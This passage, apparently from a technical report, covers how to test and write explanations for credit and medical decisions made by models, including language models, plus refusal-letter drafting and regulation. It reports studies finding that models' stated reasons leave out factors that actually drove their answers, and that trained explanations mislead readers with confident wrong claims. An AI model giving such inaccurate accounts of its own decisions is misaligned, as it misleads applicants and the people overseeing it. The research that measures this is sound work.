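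A test with few participants can reliably detect only large differences. A study that compares two groups needs about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, the average in Haag's meta-analysis. With 30 officers per group, the difference would have to be about eight times as large for the same chance of detection. A small test that finds no significant harm is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are safe.

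## Explaining decisions made by language models

A lender could also give the refused applicant's whole file to a large language model, including her bank statements and a letter about her missed payments, and ask whether to grant the loan. A hospital could do the same with a patient's record. The model's inputs are then tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a few pages of text contain thousands of them. Readers don't want a number for every token, including words like "the", so analysts usually work with sentences, or with concepts such as "missed payments" that may come up in several places.

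Removing a feature is harder too. Deleting "never" from "I have never missed a rent payment" reverses the sentence's meaning instead of removing the information about missed payments. Language models can also give different answers to the same text, so the tester has to compare how often the model refuses rather than single decisions.

The biggest difference is that the lender can ask the model why it refused. The model generates its reply as new text from the file, its earlier answer and the question. This process doesn't guarantee that the reply describes the calculation behind the refusal, so the reply needs testing like any other explanation.

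### Attribution over words and sentences

Integrated gradients and similar methods work on language models if the analyst has access to their internals. *EvalxNLP* (2025) is a toolkit that runs eight attribution methods on text models and scores the results for faithfulness, plausibility and complexity. But many of the largest models are proprietary, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* calls gradient-based checks nearly impossible for them.

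With a proprietary model, the analyst has to alter the input text and compare the model's answers. If a file has 50 sentences, deleting one at a time and running each version 30 times takes 1,500 runs, plus 30 for the original. Exact Shapley values would require more than a quadrillion versions of the file, so analysts sample from these versions or group the sentences into passages.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared such attributions with reasons that models wrote themselves. Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation of the first answer. This test measures counterfactual simulatability. It is like the simulation tests described earlier, but with a language model as the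 reader.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Most influential word | −1 to 1 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | About 2 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |

Single words probably did so badly because they mean little out of context. Fluent prose also did poorly, which gives lenders a reason to be wary of using a language model to turn a list of influential passages into a polished letter.

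### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A model's stated reasons mostly refer to concepts, so Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test concepts. Their method works as follows:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's vital signs.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The model under test answers the original and each new version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
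4. The researchers measure how far each change shifts the answers.
5. The second model checks how often the explanations give each concept as a reason.

For a question x and its altered versions x′:

effect(C) = average over x′ of [ sum over answers y of P(y | x′) × ln( P(y | x′) / P(y | x) ) ]

faithfulness(x) = correlation over concepts C between effect(C) and mention rate(C)

For example, if a model refuses a loan in 90% of runs but in only 50% after a change, the effect is 0.51. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so the researchers use a statistical model that pools results for similar concepts across questions.

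They tested three models on questions designed to reveal social bias and on questions from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model version | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (turbo-instruct) | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

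The oldest model scored best on both tasks, but each task had only 30 questions and the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is weak evidence.

One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. Claude almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less.

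In another question, GPT-4o had to choose whether a rich man or a low-income man was "generally incompetent". It almost always answered that this was undetermined, and gave the ambiguity of the question as its reason. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. So the references to wealth had contributed to the "undetermined" answers, probably because of safety training, but GPT-4o's explanations didn't mention this.

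The score covers only the concepts on the second model's list. Suppose a lender tests the refused applicant's letter and gets these invented results:

| Concept | Effect | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.3 | 100% |
| High use of the limit | 0.2 | 80% |
| Short credit history | 0.1 | 60% |
| Spelling mistakes in the letter | 0.4 | 0% |

The correlation is −0.48. Without the last row it would be exactly 1, and a model that lists the facts in a letter could easily leave out the spelling.

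### Testing the model's own counterfactual

A language model can also write a counterfactual, such as "I would have approved the loan if she had used less of her limit". The lender can test this by making that change in the file and asking the model again in a new session, where its earlier answer can't influence it. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, applied consistency checks to counterfactuals and other self-explanations, and found that faithfulness depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

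A change that flips the answer can still be useless, for example if it raises the applicant's income to a million pounds. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore tested whether the suggested changes were small as well as whether they flipped the decision. They reduced three prediction tasks to two to four features and had each model decide on every combination of feature values, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each decision. The seven models were o3, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1.

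When the researchers asked for a counterfactual, 97% of the suggestions on income data were valid, meaning they flipped the model's answer. But the changes were often far too large. o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases when asked to alter a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million. When the researchers asked for the smallest valid change, validity on the income data fell to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found a smallest valid change only 15% of the time.

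Unstable decisions don't explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed suggestions still failed under every wording.

Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer changes, which is easier than finding the smallest edit that changes it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that flipped the model's own answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Most edits stayed close to the original text, but this doesn't show that they were the smallest, because nobody can try every edit of a film review.

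Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the key evidence before editing it. The explanations became more plausible, because the edits matched the evidence that people had marked more closely, but less faithful, because the edits flipped the answer less often.

A lender can test the size of a change the model suggests rather than trust it. If the change flips the decision but is larger than necessary, the lender can shrink it step by step, rerunning the model each time, until the decision no longer flips.

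### Predicting answers to related cases

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on questions about topics such as income, heart disease and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answers to similar cases, most of them real profiles that differed in one or two features. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

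normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictors' accuracy, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. But for the ten models with reported figures, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men.

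The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher in normalised gain, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the replacements still achieved 28% to 33%, so most of the benefit did not depend on a model explaining itself. Similarly, Hong and Roth found that Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised correct predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18.

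Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of self-knowledge. They collected examples of odd model behaviour from real conversations and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misdescribed the output of some code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers gave the code's parameters neutral names. They then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each to predict whether such edits would change its own behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did when trained on the same data.

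Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Three tools for reading a model's internal activations did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effect of an edit any better than reading the conversation alone did.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because one tested ordinary explanations of fairly standard cases and the other tested specially trained explanations of surprising behaviour. Self-explanations may well be useful on average but still fail for strange decisions, which are the ones an applicant most needs explained.

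Almost all the readers in these studies were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations helped model readers far more, and on the questions both answered, the model reader's predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time. A good score with model readers is therefore weak evidence that an applicant will understand the decision.

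Newer and larger models are not reliably better at explaining their own decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that explanations improved steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but they found no clear trend among proprietary models. The newest proprietary models they tested came out in late 2025, so the results may not hold for later models.

### Explanations as examples in a prompt

A lender might also use in-context learning, which means putting past decisions and the reasons for them into the prompt for the model to imitate. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations written by people, by the model itself and by another model, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B on six benchmarks.

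Explanations from people or from another model helped more reliably than those the model wrote itself. On a test of recognising sarcasm, average accuracy was 59% with examples that had no explanations, 56% with the model's own explanations and 81% with explanations from o3-mini. On school mathematics, asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better than any of the explained examples.

These gains don't show that the explanations were faithful. The models knew the correct answers when they wrote their own explanations for the prompt, so these explanations justified the right answer and did not necessarily describe the model's own decision. Choosing the self-written explanations with the highest faithfulness scores raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average.

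The two faithfulness metrics also gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations, as metrics for feature importance often do. Some of the conflict may be due to the cut-off, since one metric counted only the top quarter as faithful.

### Models trained for attribution

Some developers build attribution into the model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. It learned language by filling in hidden tokens, so during training it often saw a "masked" token in place of real words. This token is therefore a much better reference for integrated gradients than a blank that the model never saw in training.

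Steerling-8B also has an extra layer just before its output. The layer splits the model's internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model found for itself, and a remainder. The developers' library contains more than 33,000 concepts, which a separate system labelled in the training texts. The score of each possible next token is then an exact sum:

score(token) = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

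If the next token is "refuse", the contribution of "missed payments" is a real part of the calculation. But the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts explained nothing. The useful question is how much of the score comes from named concepts. (Training discourages the model from relying on the remainder by randomly switching it off.)

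A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The sum doesn't show why the network activated a concept, and the researchers don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

On average, Steerling-8B's benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That is a small loss in performance in exchange for exact concept contributions. However, an 8-billion-parameter model is small, and a lender would still have to check that it makes good credit decisions.

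### What a refused applicant can be promised

Lenders cannot currently guarantee that the reasons a language model gives for refusing an applicant are what led to the refusal. A lender that copies those reasons into a US refusal letter without testing them risks naming factors that the model never used.

The lender can promise the applicant the results of tests on her own file. For example, it could tell her that the model refused her in 29 of 30 runs, but in only 4 of 30 after the lender removed the high use of her credit limit from the file. A full investigation of this kind by Karvonen and colleagues, with 5 to 15 edits, cost about $1 to $2. The tests have to use the same model version and instructions as the original decision, so the lender needs to keep both available. It still can't promise that nothing else mattered, because the tests cover only the changes that somebody thought of.

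A readable model should make the final decision when the relevant facts fit into a table and the law requires specific reasons, as in consumer credit. The language model can read the documents and fill in the four features of the loan example, and a scorecard can then decide. The language model may still misread a bank statement, but the applicant can check each entry against her own records and have errors corrected. This works only if the entries are facts. If the language model enters a trustworthiness score of 3 out of 10, the scorecard is easy to read, but the real decision is still hidden inside the language model.

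Some decisions, such as choosing a treatment for a patient with a long and complicated record, depend on more context than a table can hold. A clinician should choose the treatment, and can use the language model's explanation to help decide which passages of the record to read.

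## Writing the explanation and proving that it is accurate

A refusal letter has room for only a few reasons, so the lender needs a rule for choosing them that it can defend to a supervisor. It must also be able to show, perhaps years later, that each sentence in the letter accurately described the model it used.

### From features to reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed such a rule, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure of Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, has four steps:

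1. Group the features into reasons that an applicant can understand, such as "past-due accounts".
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Compute the Shapley value of each group for the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference, always switching all the features in a group together.
4. Name the groups with the largest contributions.

The first step matters more than it seems to. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated credit card data with ten features. For one applicant, whose predicted chance of default was 86%, three of the four largest contributions came from features that all measured late payment. A four-reason notice would have told her nearly the same thing three times. After grouping, past-due accounts made up 76% of the gap and the age of her credit history 30%. (Her balances lowered her risk slightly, which is why these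 add up to more than 100%.)

Grouping features also avoids creating some impossible applicants. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) groups balance, credit limit and utilisation because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. Changing only one of them would produce a record that nobody could have.

Nair and colleagues also want the model to be monotone where experts expect it, so that more missed payments, for example, never improve the score. This is sensible because a US notice need not state whether a value was too high or too low. If more inquiries could either raise or lower the score, an applicant who read "number of recent inquiries" could not know whether to make more or fewer. In Nair and colleagues' test, a network with this constraint ranked new cases slightly better than one without it.

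In the loan example, each feature is already a reason. When the reference has none of these problems, a two-reason notice lists missed payments (D) and recent inquiries (Q). It leaves out the short history (H) and high use of the limit (U), although fixing U alone would have got the applicant her loan.

### A reference near the approval line

Nair and colleagues accept any approved profile as the reference. Their example uses the 75th percentile of each feature, which gives a profile with a 1.6% chance of default, below the 25% threshold.

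In a November 2026 analysis of the procedure, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be much closer to the threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, so the natural comparison is with people who only just qualified. One example in the official comments on Regulation B compares the applicant with those who scored at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also meant to help applicants learn where they fell short, and comparing them with a near-perfect applicant does little to help with this.

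The choice completely changes the loan applicant's letter. In the invented population of past applicants, the approved people closest to the threshold all have log-odds of −0.5. They fall into three equally common groups: those with D and Q; those with H, D and Q; and those with U, D and Q. The last row uses the comments' other example, a comparison with all applicants.

| Reference | H | U | D | Q | Largest two |
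|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no problems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | D and Q |
| Approved applicants nearest the threshold, averaged | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | H and U |
| All past applicants, averaged | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | H, U and D tie |

The near-threshold reference highlights U, the problem she can fix soonest. But it gives no weight to D and Q, because everyone in the comparison has those problems too. She would have got the loan if she hadn't had them.

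"Near the approval line" can also describe different comparison groups. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, one refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and used 53% of her available credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, her delinquency contributed most. But compared with those whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, her credit use contributed most. A lender should therefore set the rule for choosing the comparison group before it sees any results.

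### The unjustified split

Shanklin and colleagues find much less support for the way the procedure divides joint effects. Giving H and U 2 each avoids counting their joint effect of 4 twice. That is a good reason to use Shapley values if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the score difference. But Regulation B doesn't define the term that way, and a notice doesn't report shares.

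The purposes of the notice, however, favor naming U. Correcting U alone would help the applicant more than correcting D or Q, but a letter that names only D and Q gives her no reason to check U for errors.

Ranking the reasons by the effect of removing each one alone does not always work either. Suppose a model added 4 if an applicant had H, U or both. For an applicant with both, removing one would leave the 4 in place, so neither would count as a reason, even though together they might have caused the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to explain why it should decide what the applicant learns.

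They also prove that the procedure ranks notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation. If a lender chose its reasons with this procedure, a good result on that test would therefore show only that the lender did the arithmetic correctly.

### Two versions of the letter

The first version gives the largest contributions, with the problem-free reference:

> We cannot offer you this loan. An automated model assessed your credit record and estimated that the risk was too high. The main reasons were missed payments and the number of recent credit inquiries.

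It leaves out H and U, and therefore the quickest way to get the loan. It also omits whom the lender compared her with and the fact that removing only one of the two named problems would not have changed the decision.

The second version gives a counterfactual:

> We cannot offer you this loan. An automated model assessed your credit record and estimated that the risk was too high. The model would have approved your application if you had been using less of your credit limit and the rest of your record had been the same.

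This is more useful to someone who wants to reapply, but it leaves out the missed payments and inquiries, so she might not notice a mistake in either. It also doesn't specify how much less of the limit she should use, or show how narrow the approval would have been, at log-odds of −0.5. In the US, it would probably not be enough on its own, because the law requires the principal reasons.

The lender can avoid most of these gaps by naming all four problems, adding the counterfactual with a specific figure, and giving a date until which it will honour the advice. It could also explain that the short history counted only in combination with high use of the limit. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes a risk in giving such detail. If a lender cites late mortgage payments combined with a large mortgage, the borrower may pay down the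 mortgage and fall behind on other loans. The risk seems small in the loan example because using less of the limit helps in any case.

Each statement in the letter needs its own evidence in the file:

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries contributed most | Shapley values of 3 and 2.5, with the reference profile |
| Lower use of the limit would have led to approval | The model's output with only U changed: −0.5 |
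| The short history counted only with high use of the limit | The model's outputs with U absent, which are the same with and without H |

### Tests of tools that lenders can buy

Many lenders buy software to find the reasons for a refusal. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation, tested such software with researchers from Stanford, using real credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave five companies the records of 3,000 refused credit card applicants and also ran four open-source tools themselves. Each tool was used to identify four features behind each refusal. The models being explained ranged from a logistic regression with a few dozen features to a neural network with hundreds.

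Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If the model accepted this "neighbour", something else must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four features, where possible in the applicant's favour, and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. These are the averages for the complex models:

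| How the tool chose four features | Neighbours accepted | Change in chance of default | Applicants who would now be approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

LIME was therefore barely better than chance on complex models. It did much better on the logistic regression, where its features lowered the chance of default by 12 points, compared with 7 for the SHAP tools in the table.

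Two other tools used SHAP but ranked features by absolute value, ignoring the sign. They did clearly worse on complex models, and one of them had 24% of neighbours accepted. This is probably because a feature that helped the applicant can have a large absolute value, so the tool may list one of her strengths as a reason for refusing her. A lender can check its own software for this mistake in a few minutes.

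The researchers also counted how many of the four features two tools had in common. Pairs of the better SHAP tools shared 2.4 on the logistic regression but only 1.8 on the complex models. The overlap rose to 3.1 when features were grouped by type of loan, the coarsest grouping, which supports the researchers' conclusion that grouping related features removes much of the disagreement. But this scheme had only four categories, so many matches would occur by chance. With 14 categories based on what the features measure, the overlap on the complex models rose only to 2.3, so two competent suppliers could still give the same person noticeably different letters.

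In a second task, companies looked for changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. Their suggestions worked for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression, 36% under a gradient boosting model and 27% under the large neural network. One tool reached 98% on the gradient boosting model, but its suggestions averaged 235 changes per applicant, too many to put in a letter.

These tests are the best public evidence on commercial tools in credit research, but they do not cover the letter because the data provider had masked the feature names, so the companies could not translate them into reasons. The models were also simpler to build than those lenders use. The simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov is newer and has known answers, but it does not compare commercial products.

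### Ten techniques scored against the AI Act

A lender in the EU might prefer a ranking based on the law. In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues scored ten techniques against the EU's AI Act. They rated each technique from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and how few features its explanations use. A legal expert then decided which properties each article requires. The final score is a weighted average between 0 and 1, in which mandatory properties count fully and partly required ones count half. The scoring for Article 86, which concerns individual decisions, excludes techniques that explain only the whole model.

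| Part of the AI Act | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| Article 86: explanations for affected people | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14: information for users and oversight | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

The method is less precise than its decimals suggest. The ratings are only opinions, even though the researchers changed all of ChatGPT's first estimates. They checked that the rankings hold under small changes in the legal weights, but they didn't test changes in the ratings, and a one-point change can alter the ranking. By the published formula, the counterfactual method DiCE ties with RuleSHAP for Article 86, although the table of winners omits DiCE. With a stability rating of 2 instead of 1, DiCE would have come second.

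SHAP gets the maximum score for including only features that influence the output. That score is hard to reconcile with the proofs by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva that an irrelevant feature can have a large Shapley value. The ranking also comes with a warning that a high score does not prove compliance. A lender can reasonably use the ranking to choose which techniques to test, but shouldn't put the score in its file as evidence.

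### What supervisors and standards ask for

Bank supervisors mostly treat explanations as part of model risk, the risk of losses or other harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Canada's Guideline E-23, which applies from May 2027, covers AI models and calls for stricter controls on riskier ones. In 2023, FinRegLab described the 2011 US guidance as broad and based on principles. Banks had to show that a model relied on sound relationships in the data and kept working when conditions changed. The guidance did not bind nonbank lenders.

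In a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards. For a lender with such a model, the other evidence in the file, such as test results and limits on where the model is used, becomes more important.

Technical standards are no more specific about accuracy. The US standards agency NIST published four principles in 2021:

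- A system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- The people who receive the explanation can understand it.
- The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

The third principle means the same as faithfulness. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes explanation methods and the aims they can serve. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the harmonised standards under the AI Act. Companies that follow such a standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Delays in writing these standards were a main reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

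None of the published guidance or standards described here sets a minimum score for faithfulness. In a 2022 circular, since withdrawn, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders to validate the accuracy of their explanation methods but named no threshold. A lender therefore has to set its own threshold, preferably before testing. FinRegLab's benchmarks are a good starting point. The named reasons should score clearly higher for faithfulness than both random features and the features most closely correlated with those reasons.

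### Whether applicants are owed a justification

Explanations that pass all these tests may still not give applicants what they need. The legal scholar Górski, in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (August 2026), called technical explanations of credit decisions a "regulatory fiction" because a lender can comply formally while the applicant learns nothing she can use.

Górski's argument depends on the difference between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. A judge doesn't have to describe the mental process behind a ruling, but does have to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, and cannot simply write that an expert witness decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score owes its customers the same kind of justification, and should explain which data it used, why those data are relevant to lending, and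 how the score affected the decision, with reference to the law and the contract.

Górski is right that a chart of SHAP values is not enough. The data protection lawyers who judged explanations of a refused loan for State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also found that the explanations lacked a justification. But some technical explanations do give people something to act on, so the claim that they give nothing is too broad. For example, an applicant can act on "You would have got the loan if you had used less of your limit". Górski's evidence comes largely from studies of lawyers who saw highlighted text or similar outputs, and refused borrowers may react differently.

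A justification without a faithful explanation would also be dangerous. The false letter about low income is a strong justification, since income is relevant to lending and the argument is easy to follow, but the model never used income. Górski suggests that language models could help write justifications, with added rules to limit false statements, but they could also produce many convincing but false letters like this one.

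The lender must therefore first show the applicant what the model used, and then justify using it. For missed payments, it could include figures in the file showing that past borrowers who missed payments defaulted more often. For the rule that a short credit history counts only when the applicant is using much of their credit limit, the lender would have to show that the pattern also holds in data the model was not trained on. If it can't justify a feature, it should remove that feature from the model rather than reword the letter.

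### What to record

For each refusal, the file should contain:

- the applicant's data as the model received them, the score, the threshold, and any other rule that affected the decision
- the model version, kept in a form that the lender can run again
- the letter exactly as the lender sent it, and the laws it is meant to satisfy
- the contribution of every group of features, including those the letter does not name
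- the altered record and new score behind each counterfactual, and how long the lender will honour it

For the method as a whole, the lender should record:

- which features belong to each reason, and why
- the reference profile or comparison group, the reason for choosing it, and the date of that choice
- the rule for selecting reasons, including what happens when two contributions tie
- the settings another analyst would need to reproduce the numbers, such as the software version and random seed
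- the test for each kind of statement, the threshold set in advance, and the results for random and correlated features
- how often the named reasons change with another seed, a retrained model or another defensible reference
- the justification for using each feature, and the person responsible for it
- the results of tests with applicants and loan officers, and any errors that applicants found in their letters
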